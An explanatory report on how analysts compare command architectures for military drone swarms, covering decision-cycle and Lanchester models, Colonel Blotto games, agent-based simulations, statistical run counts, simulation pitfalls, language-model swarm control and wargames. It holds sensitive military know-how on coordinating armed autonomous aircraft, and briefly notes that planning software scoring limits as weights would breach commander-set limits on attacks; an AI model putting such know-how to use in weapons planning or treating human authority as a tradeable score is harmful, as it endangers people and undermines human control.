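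Each node in the network is a decision-maker that goes repeatedly through observing, making sense of what it has observed, deciding and acting. Its position in this cycle is an angle, θ, like the hand of a clock. Four other quantities determine how fast the hand moves:

- ω is the node's natural speed, at which it would go through the cycle if left alone.
- σ is the strength of the links within a force, which pull its nodes into step.
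- ζ is the strength of the links to opposing nodes, which is how strongly a node responds to them.
- φ is the lead that a node tries to keep over the opponents it faces.

For a Blue node, the equation is:

rate of change of θ = ω − σ × sum of sin(θ − θ of each linked Blue node) − ζ × sum of sin(θ − θ of each linked Red node − φ)

The first sine is positive when a node is slightly ahead of its Blue neighbour, which slows the node down, and negative when it is slightly behind, which speeds it up. The last term acts in the same way on the gap between the node and Red, except that it is zero when Blue is ahead by φ. Staying in step with Blue can therefore conflict with getting ahead of Red.

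The link to combat needs two more quantities. O measures how well a force is in step, from 0 when its nodes are spread evenly around the cycle to 1 when they are all at the same point. Δ is Blue's average lead over Red. With κ for the physical quality of the weapons, the values that go into Lanchester's equations are:

Blue's effectiveness = κ × O of Blue × (1 + sin Δ) ÷ 2

Red's effectiveness = κ × O of Red × (1 − sin Δ) ÷ 2

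When the machines within each force are in step and neither force leads the other, each force's effectiveness is half of κ. If Blue leads by 30 degrees, a twelfth of a cycle, its effectiveness rises to 75% of κ and Red's falls to 25%. If each side starts with 100 machines and this lead stays constant, about 82 of Blue's machines would survive. With a lead of 90 degrees, Red's effectiveness is zero and Blue loses nothing.

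Nobody measured these advantages in a battle. Ahern and colleagues chose the formula because the advantage rises smoothly as one side pulls ahead. The formula also gives a large advantage for a small lead. A lead of just over six degrees, or about five seconds in a five-minute cycle, cuts the slower side's effectiveness to 80% of the other's. The angle also wraps around, so a force three-quarters of a cycle ahead counts as a quarter of a cycle behind.

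### What the network's shape changed

The first test set a hierarchy, Blue, against a looser network, Red, with 21 nodes each. Blue had one node at the top, four below it and 16 at the bottom. Each pair of Red nodes had a 40% chance of being linked, which gives about 84 links on average, compared with Blue's 20. Blue's links were 16 times as strong as Red's, to represent training and discipline. Each of Blue's 16 bottom nodes faced one Red node, and both forces started with the same total strength.

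Ahern and colleagues then varied the lead each side aimed for. Red won over a wider range of settings, which they attribute to its denser network. But Red's nodes also had a natural speed about 10% higher on average, and a simplified version of the model without the links inside each force produced a similar map of wins and losses. Red's speed may therefore explain much of the result, so the test is weak evidence against hierarchies.

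The results also depended on how losses affected command. If losses weakened a force's ability to track the opponent's decisions, Red's advantage grew, and with some settings Red won whatever lead Blue aimed for. If losses made a force track the opponent more closely, the sides became nearly even and many battles ended in stalemate. In one of these runs, Red's nodes became so tightly coupled to Blue's that Red's own nodes fell out of step with each other, and Red's effectiveness collapsed.

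A second test showed that links within a force can also be too strong. The two sides had identical networks of 12 nodes, with three nodes at the front and two-thirds of each side's fighting strength in two nodes at the rear. Stronger links moved reserves forward faster but also tied the front nodes to the rhythm of the rear nodes. When the strength of Red's internal links was zero, Blue did best with a link strength of about 0.6. Red began to win when Blue's link strength rose above 1.

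The third test put 50 linked Blue nodes against five separate Red ones of the same total strength. Blue could win with slightly weaker weapons if its links were strong enough to bring up the reserves but not so strong that it stopped responding to Red. One version of the model measured how closely nodes were in step across the whole force, which penalised Red's separate nodes for being out of step with each other. Blue's links helped much less in another version, which compared only neighbouring nodes.

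The finding about overly strong links is the most useful one for choosing an architecture, because real forces also have to balance agreement within a group against reacting to the enemy. A group leader who waits until every member agrees may be slow to react. The figure of 0.6 can't be applied to a real force, since nobody knows what link strength corresponds to a radio network or a staff routine.

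The model's links also carry no messages that could arrive late or overload a radio, whereas full exchange among 100 aircraft takes 9,900 messages a round. Central assignment and auctions have no obvious counterpart in the model either. *Mathematical modelling of decision cycles in a competitive environment with neutral parties* (2022) adds groups that belong to neither side, and shows that how the modeller connects decision-making to the contest can change which quantities matter most.

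### Games between command structures

Game theory accounts for opponents who change their plans by letting each side choose in response to the other. *King of the Hill* (2023) proposes a game-theoretic framework for testing command structures. Two opposing swarms compete in a virtual environment, and the analyst changes how they are organised to find out whether better command can make up for smaller numbers. This allows quick comparisons, but a structure that wins under one environment's rules might not win under different rules.

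A small example with invented numbers shows why the opponent's choice matters. The table gives Blue's chance of success with two architectures against two kinds of attack.

| Blue's architecture | Red attacks the command centre | Red jams the links between aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| Central | 30% | 70% |
| Distributed | 80% | 40% |

If Red knows which architecture Blue has, Blue can count on only a 30% chance of success with central control or 40% with distributed control. A force that could use either, and chose by tossing a coin before each mission, would succeed 55% of the time whatever Red did. An analyst who tested both architectures against only one kind of attack would miss this gain of 15 percentage points over distributed control alone.

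Researchers now want software to play such games for large forces. *UC-PSRO* (2026) is motivated by a US Air Force request for software that works out courses of action for both a Blue swarm and a Red opponent, with a target of 200 drones. The method represents the commander's intent as weights on different aims. Training covers many sets of weights, so a commander can change them later without retraining the software.

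A weighted sum can express the commander's preferences, such as whether speed matters more than saving aircraft. The commander's limits, such as the requirement for human authority, have to be separate constraints. Otherwise the software will send forces across a river that the commander has put off limits whenever a launcher on the far side is worth enough points.

### Dividing a force into many small units

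Colonel Blotto is a much older game about dividing forces. In *A Continuous Colonel Blotto Game* (Gross and Wagner, 1950), Blotto and an enemy attack a set of hills at the same time, each with a fixed number of units. In the usual version, whoever sends more units to a hill wins it. *Move Over, Prisoner's Dilemma* (Paarporn and Marden, 2026) traces the idea to the mathematician Émile Borel in 1921 and explains why players generally have to randomise. If Blotto always splits 99 units evenly among three hills, an enemy with 99 units can ignore one hill, send 49 and 50 to the others, and win two out of three.

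Grana, Lamb and O'Donoughue (2021), in *Findings on Mosaic Warfare from a Colonel Blotto Game*, a study from the research organisation RAND, used the game to test an idea behind mosaic warfare, that many small units are better than a few large ones. Small units have an advantage because they waste less force. If Red has to send its force in blocks of 25 and puts 75 on one hill, 25 on the second and none on the third, Blue can win the second hill with 26 single units and the third with one. Blue then wins two of the three hills with 27 units against Red's 100. Blue does not know Red's split in advance, so its real advantage is smaller.

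The advantage shrank as the forces grew. One likely reason is that a block of 25 is a quarter of a force of 100 but only a fortieth of a force of 1,000, so a large force can be spread fairly evenly even in blocks. But the advantage persisted at every size when units had different capabilities and the hills rewarded those capabilities differently.

They also let units fail at random. If each unit has a 10% chance of failing, a force of four large units and a force of 100 small ones both lose a tenth of their strength on average. But the force of four has a 34% chance of losing at least a quarter of its strength, while the force of 100 has a chance below one in 10,000. *The Benefits of Fractionation in Competitive Resource Allocation* (Lamb, Grana and O'Donoughue, 2021), a journal version of the work, reports that small units made a force more robust to failure when resources were scarce but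 not when they were plentiful.

DARPA, which was promoting mosaic warfare, paid for the research. Grana and colleagues recommend adding more realistic targets, mixed forces of large and small units, and the difference between a sensor that works all day and a missile that works once. (RAND also studied mosaic warfare with an agent-based model.)

The game also leaves out the work of coordinating units, which is a bigger gap for choosing an architecture. Blotto can place 100 units as easily as four. If each unit needs a 30-second decision every 20 minutes, as in the staffing example, four units keep one person busy 10% of the time, while 100 units need four people, each busy about 63% of the time. The study supports having many small units if somebody can command them, but it doesn't compare ways of commanding them.

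In *The Division of Assets in Multiagent Systems*, Paarporn, Chandan and colleagues (2021) study a problem closer to command. Two sub-colonels fight a common opponent on two battlefields, and each allocates a share of the force independently, like two lieutenants whom jamming has cut off from each other. Paarporn and colleagues find that working out how large each share should be is far from simple, even in this small case. A commander who expects the network to split therefore can't assume that equal shares are best.

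### Thresholds and assumptions

Small models are useful for finding where an option stops working. If Blue has 110 machines against Red's 100, the square law implies that each Blue machine must keep at least 83% of its effectiveness for Blue to match Red. If each attack takes four minutes, that allows a delay of up to 50 seconds per attack. An architecture that always adds a minute therefore fails, and there is little point in simulating it in detail, unless Blue can get more machines or make the decisions while its machines are still flying to their targets.

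When human approval is required, the same calculation shows how many extra machines Blue needs to make up for the delay. An approval that takes 80 seconds, as in the earlier example with a slow link, cuts effectiveness to 75%, so Blue needs 116 machines to match 100. If a queue stretches the wait to four minutes, Blue needs 142. A planner can compare the cost of those extra machines with the cost of more supervisors or better radios.

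*Scaling and Trade-offs in Multi-agent Autonomous Systems* (2026) models fights between swarms and searches under attack. It describes "break points" beyond which a larger swarm performs no better, or even worse. Finding these points early can save planners from simulating forces that are too large.

However, a threshold can come from a modelling mistake. Walton, Kaminer and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling Large-Scale Adversarial Swarm Engagements using Optimal Control*, calculated how many defending drones could protect a valuable target from a swarm. The answer depended substantially on how the model treated losses. One version tracked each defender's chance of survival but let defenders that had almost certainly been destroyed keep repelling attackers. The defences that the optimisation software found relied on this flaw, which Walton and colleagues call "ghost herding". They caught the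 error by comparing the results with simulations that removed each destroyed drone. An analyst who had only the faulty version could have recommended too small a force.

The value of a faster decision is an even more important assumption, because it is often the reason for considering distributed control. *Note on the Combat Value of Intelligence and Command Control Systems*, an early letter, used equations like Lanchester's to show that more efficient command can be worth a substantial increase in numbers. The square law gives the same answer, but only after somebody has decided how much a delay reduces effectiveness. Ahern and colleagues calculate which side gets ahead, but they assume what being ahead is worth, so their model can't be evidence that faster decisions win battles.

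Analysts can at least check how much their results depend on the assumption. In Ahern and colleagues' formula, a side that is 30 degrees behind needs 174 machines to match 100. If a lead had only a fifth of the effect, that side would need 111. An architecture that ranks first under both values is a reasonable candidate for further testing. If the ranking changes between them, the analyst needs a better estimate of how much effect a lead has, for example from a simulation in which each machine has to find its target before it can attack.

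## Simulating the force machine by machine

An agent-based simulation gives every machine and person its own rules, so the programmer does not have to assume how much harm a one-minute delay does. If a launcher drives off during that minute, the program records whether an aircraft finds it again. The programmer still has to make many smaller assumptions about cameras, radios, people and the enemy, and a wrong one can go unnoticed through thousands of runs.

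### Building the comparison

For the force of 100 aircraft, the program needs a square of country with, say, five launchers and 500 lorries in it, and a clock that advances one second at a time. Each second, every aircraft moves, scans the ground below, reads its messages and applies its rules: keep clear of other aircraft, stay west of the river, go home when fuel is low, and otherwise carry on with the current task. When a vehicle comes into view, the program draws a random number between 0 and 1. If the vehicle is a launcher, the aircraft reports a launcher when the number is below 0.95. If it is a lorry, the aircraft mistakenly reports a launcher when the number is below 0.02.

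If the program drew a new random number every second instead of once per visit, a lorry in view for a minute would have a 70% chance of causing a false report. An architecture that sent many aircraft for second looks would then do badly because of this error.

The simplest model of a poor radio link loses each message independently, but jamming and hills tend to cut a link for a while and then let it recover. *Decentralized Multi-Robot Task Allocation Under Degraded Communication* tested both kinds of loss, and a third in which distance weakens the signal. In one of its settings, a quarter of messages fail overall, but after one failure the next message has an 85% chance of failing too. Failures then come in runs of nearly seven on average, compared with 1.3 when losses are independent. This makes a big difference if aircraft presume that a neighbour is dead after five missed messages in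 a row. The chance that any given five consecutive messages all fail is about 0.1% with independent losses and 13% with bursts, for the same average loss.

The supervisor needs rules too. A basic version answers requests in order, takes a random time over each, and is sometimes wrong. If requests arrive at random and decision times follow the usual (exponential) distribution, one supervisor's queue has an average wait of:

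average wait = share of time busy ÷ (requests the person can answer per minute − requests arriving per minute)

The lieutenant with 20 aircraft receives one request a minute and can answer two, so a request waits half a minute on average. With 35 aircraft, 1.75 requests arrive each minute and the wait rises to three and a half minutes, even though the lieutenant can still keep up.

A realistic simulated supervisor would also tire, hurry when the queue grows and agree too readily with the machine. The rates for these behaviours have to come from experiments with people. In *Adapting Modeling & Simulation for Network Enabled Operations*, an account of British defence modelling, Moffat (2011) describes fitting a statistical model to people's choices in some decision games and testing it on other games.

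Red's rules can determine the result. A jammer beside the ground station mainly tests central assignment, while one over the search area also tests auctions. A fairer comparison lets Red try the same large number of plans against each architecture and keeps the most damaging plan found for each.

A comparison of architectures should change only the part of the program that assigns tasks. It should keep the same aircraft, cameras, radios and supervisors, and reuse the random numbers that place the launchers and lorries, so that each architecture faces the same easy and difficult layouts.

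### Choosing what to count

A measure of effectiveness is a number that shows how well the force achieved the commander's goal, such as the share of launchers it found within an hour. The number of messages sent may help explain a result, but it is not a measure of effectiveness, because the commander's goal is not to reduce messages. Attacks outside the commander's limits need a separate count, because human authority is a requirement.

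Average completion times can hide failed missions when they cover only successful runs. Horaira (2026), in *Decentralised Drone Swarm Formation under Silent Failures with ACO Pheromone Claims*, simulated 34 drones arranging themselves into a picture such as a star or a heart. Each drone had to claim one place in the picture, much as each search aircraft needs its own area. In the hardest setting, half of all messages failed and the radios had a very short range. In one method, claims never expired, so a single mistaken claim could block a place permanently. In successful runs, this method took a median of 204 steps to form the picture, close to the 190 steps of Horaira's own method. But it succeeded in only 5% of runs, compared with 98% for Horaira's method.

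Horaira therefore also calculated a score that counts each failure as twice the time limit. In a second set of runs, the two methods scored 2,883 and 620, where lower is better. Reporting only the completion times of successful missions can make the least reliable architecture look like one of the fastest.

### How many runs are enough

Suppose one architecture succeeds in 60% of missions and another in 65%. Analysts who don't know this need enough runs to tell the difference from luck. By convention, they accept a 5% chance of announcing a difference that doesn't exist, and want an 80% chance of detecting one that does. The number of runs for each architecture is then:

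runs = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁ × (1 − p₁) + p₂ × (1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates, and the values 1.96 and 0.84 correspond to the 5% significance level and 80% power. The term in square brackets is 0.24 + 0.2275, and the squared difference is 0.0025, which gives about 1,470 runs per architecture. With only 100 runs each, the analysts would detect the difference about 11% of the time.

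| True success rates | Runs needed for each architecture |
|---|---|
| 60% and 80% | About 80 |
| 60% and 70% | About 350 |
| 60% and 65% | About 1,470 |
| 60% and 61% | About 37,500 |

Using the same layouts for both architectures can reduce these numbers. If the better architecture alone succeeds in 10% of layouts, the worse one alone succeeds in 5%, and both have the same outcome in the rest, about 470 layouts are enough to detect the five-point difference. Comparing more architectures requires more runs. Four architectures form six pairs, and each pair is another chance of a false alarm. Dividing the 5% false-alarm rate among the six pairs raises the number of runs needed with separate layouts from 1,470 to about 2,260.

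More runs reduce only the error from chance, so a million runs of a wrong model give a precise but wrong answer. They can also make trivial differences look important. In easy conditions, Horaira's method scored 104 steps and its closest rival scored 101. The difference was statistically significant, with a probability below one in 1,000 of arising by chance if the methods were equally good. But at ten steps a second, it amounts to about a third of a second.

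### Varying many conditions at once

Analysts often start from a standard case and change one condition at a time, which can miss the worst combinations. Shortening the radio range might lower an architecture's success rate by five percentage points, and doubling the force might do the same, but both together might lower it by 40 because twice as many aircraft are trying to send messages through the few that remain in range.

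Testing every combination is rarely practical. Seven conditions with five values each give 78,125 combinations, even if each is run only once. A space-filling design uses a much smaller set of combinations, spread as evenly as possible over the whole range. Each run provides information about every condition, so the analyst needs fewer repetitions of each combination than in a comparison of two fixed cases.

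Jablonski, Mezzacappa and colleagues (2024), in *Simulation Experimentation of Swarms*, show how this works for a US Army simulator. They measured how long simulated drones took to find 90% of 919 survivors in a model of Kobe after the 1995 earthquake. They varied the number of drones from 10 to 50, the radio range from 50 to 800 metres, and the shares of three kinds of drone: relays that kept the network together, searchers that stayed close to one another, and searchers that spread out.

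They chose 1,000 combinations and ran each ten times with some of the survivors in new places. They trained a neural network on 750 of the combinations to predict the search time, used another 150 to help set up the network, and kept the last 100 to test it. It predicted the test times well, except for one that it clearly underestimated. An analyst can use such a network to estimate results for thousands of further combinations in seconds, but only within the ranges it was trained on, so an estimate for 200 drones would be a guess.

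### Plan quality and delay

The advantage of central assignment is a better overall plan. *To Centralize or Not To Centralize* (Hu, Bruno and colleagues, 2018) tested this with 12 real Parrot drones and then with simulated swarms of up to 20,000. Under central control, a server compared the drones' sensors, positions and batteries and gave each task to the most suitable drone. Under distributed control, each free drone took the first task it could do from a shared list. The tasks included flying routes and recognising people, buildings and other drones.

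With 12 drones, both arrangements made decisions in a few thousandths of a second, and tasks generally finished sooner under central control. With 1,000 simulated drones, central control still gave better assignments but took much longer to make them, while the delay under distributed control hardly changed. Central control's advantage in assignment quality grew when the drones had different sensors, batteries and processors, because choosing the right drone then mattered more.

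Hu and colleagues' charts show the central delay staying within about 0.6 seconds even with 20,000 devices, though they call it prohibitive for large swarms. That is far too long for avoiding a collision, but it makes little difference to a request that will wait 30 seconds for a person. About a third of the delay came from exchanging messages, and the rest from checking the drones' condition and choosing among them. When they simulated a faster network and several planners working in parallel, the delay fell enough to suggest that central control could work at that scale. The exact times reflect 2018 hardware, but the finding that delay grows with the number of devices is more durable. *Autonomous Navigation at the Nano-Scale* (2026), a review of very small drones, also describes central delay as rising in proportion to the size of the swarm.

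Their distributed design was weak, though, because the drones didn't exchange information and the list of tasks was stored on a central server. Hu and colleagues suggest that letting neighbours share their availability could narrow the gap.

Horaira's comparison included stronger distributed methods. In one, drones claimed places by a rule based on ant trails, where a claim strengthens while the drone keeps repeating it and fades when the drone goes silent. The closest rival was a version of the CBBA auction in which claims also fade. The central planner knew every drone's position and calculated the best assignment.

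| Method | Median steps, normal conditions | Median steps, hardest conditions | Success, hardest conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central planner | 95 | 100 | 100% |
| Tuned CBBA with fading claims | 104 | 183 | 99% |
| Tuned ant-trail method | 104 | 190 | 98% |

In normal conditions, good distributed methods were therefore within about 10% of the best possible plan. The central planner's advantage in the hardest conditions is harder to interpret, because lost messages never affected the planner. Its result is the most that central control could achieve with perfect links, and a real ground station losing half its messages would do worse.

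The distributed methods also varied widely in how long they took. Of 120 runs of the ant-trail method in the hardest conditions, 96 finished within 800 steps, 21 took between 800 and 1,500, and three never finished. A commander who planned around the median of 190 steps would badly underestimate the time needed for one mission in five.

### When links and machines fail

The simulations support distributed control's reputation for coping better with failures only for some kinds of failure. Hu and colleagues cut off a random 10% of drones every few seconds. Under distributed control, the tasks that finished took 56% longer on average than under central control, and another 18% never finished. The central server detected when a drone was out of reach and reassigned its task, whereas under distributed control no drone detected that another had dropped out.

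This result depends on the server's survival. The main argument for distributed control is that a force may lose its centre, but neither Hu and colleagues nor Horaira simulated the centre being destroyed or cut off from the whole force. For example, if a central force succeeded in 80% of missions with its centre and 20% without it, and a distributed force succeeded in 65%, the distributed force would be better whenever the chance of losing the centre exceeded 25%. Analysts can find the central force's two success rates by simulation, but the chance of losing the centre depends on the opponent.

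A distributed force has to infer from a machine's silence that it has been lost. Horaira destroyed half the simulated drones without telling the others and measured how long the survivors took to restore the most important parts of the picture. The central planner, which had immediate information on which drones were left, took 27 steps. The CBBA version took 128 and the ant-trail method 186. With the ant-trail method, a destroyed drone's claim had to fade for about 79 steps before another drone could take its place.

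Making claims fade faster would speed up repairs, but then a drone whose messages were only being jammed would lose its place to a neighbour. The best method can also change as jamming gets worse. The method with permanent claims did worst when half the messages failed, but with 80% of messages lost and the shortest radio range, it formed the picture in 97% of runs, compared with 77% for the ant-trail method and 7% for the CBBA version. A force that sets its timing for moderate jamming may therefore do very badly under heavy jamming, even though its control is distributed in both cases.

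When machines have different jobs, it also matters which ones are lost. The review *A Classification of Heterogeneity in Uncrewed Vehicle Swarms* (2026) warns that losing one relay can split a swarm. A simulation that removes 10% of the machines at random will usually miss the relay whose loss does the most harm.

If no architecture is best in all conditions, a force might switch between them. *Facultative Swarming* (2026) groups the reasons for leaving central control into three kinds: a shortage of something it needs, such as bandwidth or time; a threat that makes the centre a liability, such as an enemy tracking its radio signals; and the loss of something it depends on, including the human operator. The switch also needs testing. If 60 aircraft treat the centre as lost and 40 still follow its orders, the force has two plans at once. If the aircraft switch because they have lost the operator,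 they have also lost the person who approves attacks.

### Message load and duplicated work

With distributed control, the message load can grow faster than the force. In Horaira's simulation, each drone broadcast its whole table of claims at every step. In a swarm of 34, each drone received 34 entries from each of about 17 neighbours, or 578 entries a step. In a swarm of 300, each received 300 entries from each of 37 neighbours, or 11,100 entries a step. The swarm was about nine times as large, but each drone received 19 times as much information. Sending only the claims that had changed would reduce this load. The simulation set no limit on bandwidth, so the extra messages did not reduce the larger swarm's performance.

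*Decentralized Multi-Robot Task Allocation Under Degraded Communication* compared six distributed methods on message load, travel and computing time. Four simulated robots had to visit ten targets on a grid. The core study had 112,500 runs, with the same 500 layouts used under each of 25 link conditions. If a robot's report of a completed visit was lost, another robot might visit the same target, which the program counted as duplicated work.

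No method was best on every measure. With imperfect links, DGA, in which each robot evolves complete plans for the team, kept the longest route any robot travelled to an average of 24.49 steps. This was the lowest of any method, which matters if the commander wants the mission over quickly. DMCHBA, in which each robot solves the same matching problem for itself, averaged 24.78 steps and sent the fewest messages. HIPC, in which each robot predicts what its neighbours will do, had the lowest total travel, which matters if fuel is short. With perfect links, DMCHBA took about five milliseconds to plan for ten targets, and DGA took 1.3 seconds.

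DMCHBA looks like a good compromise for a small, cheap drone because it does about 1% worse on the longest route but needs far less computing. But all six methods were distributed, so the benchmark can't show whether a planner should choose distributed control. It also used only four robots, so its results may not hold for 100 aircraft.

### Splitting one platform into several machines

Some forces divide abilities as well as tasks among their machines. RAND's *Modeling Rapidly Composable, Heterogeneous, and Fractionated Forces* (2021) used an agent-based model to compare all-in-one platforms with smaller ones that each carried only some of the abilities. Against simple targets, which need few abilities, the divided force worked faster. Against complex targets, it had an advantage only with orchestration, RAND's term for bringing the right machines together. RAND compared several methods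 of orchestration and concluded that orchestration was a critical need for future investment.

Ten complex targets might each need a sensor, a jammer and a weapon at the same time. Ten aircraft that each carry all three can cover them, one per target. If ten sensor aircraft, ten jammers and ten armed aircraft replace them, and each chooses a target at random, any one target has a 65% chance of getting at least one sensor aircraft. It has only a 28% chance of getting all three kinds, so on average fewer than three of the ten targets would get what they need.

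If there are instead 30 simple targets, ten for each ability, the specialised aircraft reach about 20 at once even when they choose at random among the targets they suit. That is twice as many as the ten all-in-one aircraft reach. A divided force therefore does better with little coordination when each target needs only one ability, but coordination is essential when a target needs several. An auction that awards each job separately might send a sensor and a jammer to such a target but no weapon, so the architecture needs a way to award all of a target's jobs or none.

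DARPA funded this study, as it did the one based on Colonel Blotto. The model was also deliberately simple, so the study gives stronger evidence that orchestration matters than that any particular architecture provides it.

### A swarm for an infantry company

*Employment of Intelligence, Surveillance, and Reconnaissance Drone Swarms* (Gulosh, 2018), a Naval Postgraduate School thesis, compared hierarchical and emergent swarms in a fuller battle. A simulated Marine infantry company cleared difficult ground against a capable enemy, in a scenario drawn from a mission in Afghanistan that Gulosh had taken part in. The company had a hierarchical swarm, an emergent swarm or its usual single reconnaissance drone. Gulosh measured how long the company took to identify the first enemy fighter and how many casualties it suffered. The swarm experiments used a space-filling design with 129 combinations,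 and the whole study included 30,000 simulated missions.

On average, both swarms let the company's fire support team attack two to three times as many enemy fighters as the single drone did. With the hierarchical swarm, American casualties fell by up to 50%. The preferred hierarchy had 12 drones in two groups of six, with four in each group to search and two to check what they found. The preferred emergent swarm had 15 drones. Including replacements, the company would need 48 drones for the hierarchy and 60 for the emergent swarm in a battle of two and a half hours. But the emergent swarm could use less capable sensors because its drones' fields of view overlapped.

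The 50% figure is probably too high as a forecast, because it belongs to a configuration that Gulosh chose after seeing the results. If 129 configurations were all equally good, and each estimate had a typical error of five percentage points, the best would by luck look about 13 points better than average. Running the chosen configuration again with new random numbers would correct for this.

The model also couldn't give drones new tasks during the battle, which is much of a group leader's job, so it is hard to tell how much of the hierarchy's advantage came from command and how much from the way its drones flew. The thesis warns that its programs are not validated. Its comparison of architectures is a 2018 result from one scenario, but its finding that a small difference in swarm size multiplies over a long battle should hold more widely.

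### Forces that take orders from language models

Newer simulations put a language model between the commander and the drones. *Say the Mission, Execute the Swarm* (2026) tested several models with ten simulated drones, measuring how correctly and efficiently each model managed the swarm and how much text it processed. It ran each combination of model and task ten times, always from the same starting conditions and in clear, stable weather.

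With only ten runs, a model that succeeded every time could still have a true success rate as low as 74%, at 95% confidence. Only the language model's output varied between runs, so they measured how consistent the model was, not whether it would cope with wind, a lost drone or a failing link. The study compared language models only with one another, so it gives no evidence that they assign tasks better than an auction or a conventional planner.

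A language model that plans for the whole force is a form of central assignment and has the same strengths and weaknesses. *Vision-and-Language Navigation for UAVs* (2026), a survey, describes a compromise in which the drones' software is trained with information about the whole situation, but each drone then acts on what it can observe itself, so the planner is needed only during training.

There is more evidence about teams of language-model agents doing office and software work. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) compared single agents with independent, centralised, decentralised and hybrid teams in 260 configurations, each with the same amount of computing. Errors grew by different amounts in different architectures. According to *SPD-RAG* (2026), which cites an earlier version of the paper with 180 configurations, central coordination improved results by 80.9% on tasks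 that agents could do in parallel. Independent agents multiplied errors by 17.2, compared with 4.4 for centralised teams.

Those figures support having somebody check the work, but "independent" here means agents that don't coordinate at all, so the comparison provides little evidence about auctions or consensus. The study's formula for predicting performance explained only about 37% of the variation between configurations. If architecture and task explain so little even in software work, there is little reason to expect the same ranking for aircraft with failing radios.

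### How the set-up can decide the result

A simulation's assumptions sometimes determine its result. In *Human-LLM Synergy in Context-Aware Adaptive Architecture for Scalable Drone Swarm Operation*, Sadik, Ashfaq and colleagues (2025) had a language model choose among central control, a hierarchy and "holonic" control, in which drones form their own teams. They reported that central control could sustain 14 drones, the hierarchy 44 and holonic control 126.

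Sadik and colleagues' published algorithm tracks only batteries. Two drones join in each round, each with 700 units of energy. In a force of N drones, each drone uses 10 + 5N units a round under central control, 10 + 3√N in the hierarchy and 11 under holonic control. The force stops growing when drones run out of energy as fast as new ones arrive, which happens when the whole force uses 1,400 units a round. Solving for N by hand gives about 16, 46 and 127 drones, almost exactly the simulated results. The ranking therefore comes from the three energy formulas, which Sadik and colleagues assumed. Readers can detect this problem by checking whether a simulation's inputs already contain its conclusion. Sadik and colleagues also say that holonic control increases message traffic, yet they assumed it uses the least energy for communication.

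*Experimenting with the Mosaic Warfare Concept* (Cayirci, AlNabet and colleagues, 2022) says that a force of many small units needs excellent communications and good algorithms for distributed decisions, and that flaws in either could be catastrophic. The first experiments excluded those algorithms in order to test the wider concept separately. That can be a reasonable first step, but a favourable result would still depend on a control system that the experiments did not test.

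An assumption of perfect links is easy to spot when a report gives no rate of message loss, but harder when the analysts chose their settings with perfect links and added losses later. *Bundle Length Tradeoffs in Decentralized Multi-Robot Task Allocation Under Degraded Communications* (2026) measured how much this can affect results. When every message arrived, two distributed methods, ACBBA and PI, had the lowest total travel if robots planned up to 12 tasks ahead. When messages were lost, planning two ahead was best. Keeping the setting of 12 increased total travel by 14.4% for ACBBA and 7.2% for PI, and lengthened the longest route by 30.0% and 41.8%, respectively. HIPC still did best with 12, so keeping that setting for every method would have made HIPC look better than the others.

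A simulation may also exempt some messages from loss. In *Decentralized Multi-Robot Task Allocation Under Degraded Communication*, collision warnings always arrived. In a separate test of planning before the mission, DMCHBA stayed stable however poor the links were, because every robot already had all the information and the method sent no messages. Papers usually mention such exemptions where they describe the method, not beside the results.

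Simulations often leave out the human supervisor, which amounts to assuming one who never tires. Sadik and colleagues include a human operator in their diagram, but their algorithm has no decision time or error rate for one. Leaving out the wait for decisions makes the architecture that relies most on people's answers look better than it is. If central assignment sends every doubtful sighting to the lieutenant with 35 aircraft, the average wait is three and a half minutes. If group leaders filter out half of the sightings first, it is about 23 seconds. A model with instant answers would miss this difference. Analysts can check for this problem by raising the decision time from seconds to minutes and noting where the ranking of architectures changes.

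Tuning a new method more than its rivals gives it an unfair advantage. With settings chosen by hand, Horaira's ant-trail method succeeded in 72% of runs in the hardest conditions and the rival CBBA method in 89%. After a computer search tuned both with the same budget, the rates rose to 98% and 99%. If Horaira had tuned only the ant-trail method, it would have appeared better by nine percentage points. Warning signs include an "optimised" method compared with rivals on default settings, or a report that omits how much tuning each method received.

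Tuning for too few conditions also does harm. Horaira repeated the search using only two shapes and the two middle levels of difficulty. The resulting settings did 16% better than the hand-chosen ones in those conditions. But in the hardest conditions, none of the runs with the tuned settings formed the heart, one of the two shapes used in tuning, while 63% of runs with the hand-chosen settings did.

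A method can also become too specialized against an opponent that never changes. *The American Way of Swarm* (Schuety and Will, 2018), another Naval Postgraduate School thesis, used a genetic algorithm to develop local rules for drones defending a base. The algorithm tried many sets of rules, kept the more successful ones, and combined and altered them to produce new sets. It trained the defenders and the attackers in turn across 780,000 games, so that each side had to respond to the other's improvements.

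Training the swarm reduced average damage to the base by 78–82%, but the untrained rules were close to random, so a large improvement is unsurprising. Schuety and Will argue that centralised control limits a swarm's speed and flexibility. This comparison does not test that claim because it included no centrally controlled force.

Training both sides is much better than keeping one Red plan throughout. But the main figure comes from games against a baseline attacker, and defenders that have learned to beat one style of attack may fail against another. A report has this weakness if Red follows the same plan in training and in the final test. Testing the finished rules against attackers not used in training would help, especially if some were people trying to find a flaw.

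## Wargames with people in command

Wargames put people in command of Blue and, ideally, of Red. A person playing Red can look for flaws by trying things that no programmer wrote into Red's rules, and a person commanding Blue may respond in ways that nobody expected. Umpires, known as White, run the game and decide the results of the players' moves, which is called adjudication. They may use a computer model, expert judgment or both. The aircraft and radios are still imaginary, so a wargame can be wrong about them in the same ways as a simulation.

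### What players add

Wargames with human players can reveal behavior that a simulation would show only if its programmer had thought of it. A simulated supervisor answers requests at a measured or guessed rate, but a real lieutenant who suddenly has 60 aircraft might stop answering and telephone a colleague, misread the map, or insist on choosing each aircraft by hand. If a force uses auctions to decide which aircraft takes a second look, a nervous player might order every group to ask permission first. The force would then have central control in practice, along with a queue that its designers never planned for.

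*Mosaic wargame series* (OR/MS Today, 2019), an account by the games' designers, reports that as players got to know the planning software, they found new ways to use it and new jobs for it. It concludes that such software would have to be developed through repeated releases and feedback, because each version gives people new ideas about what it is for.

A game takes many people a day or more, so there are usually too few games to measure small differences. Games are better for finding out how a plan goes wrong. War Room (2026), the US Army War College's online journal, quotes a Scientific American correspondent who watched a game at the college in 1914. The correspondent wrote that the officers played "to profit by the very mistakes made" rather than to see who would win.

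### A fair comparison of two architectures

Suppose planners want to compare a hierarchy with auctions for the force of 100 aircraft. Both versions of Blue need the same aircraft, radios and mission, and the same number of people with the same training. If one version starts with more people, nobody can tell whether it did better because of its architecture or its extra staff. The comparison may show that one architecture needs fewer people, which would be a useful result.

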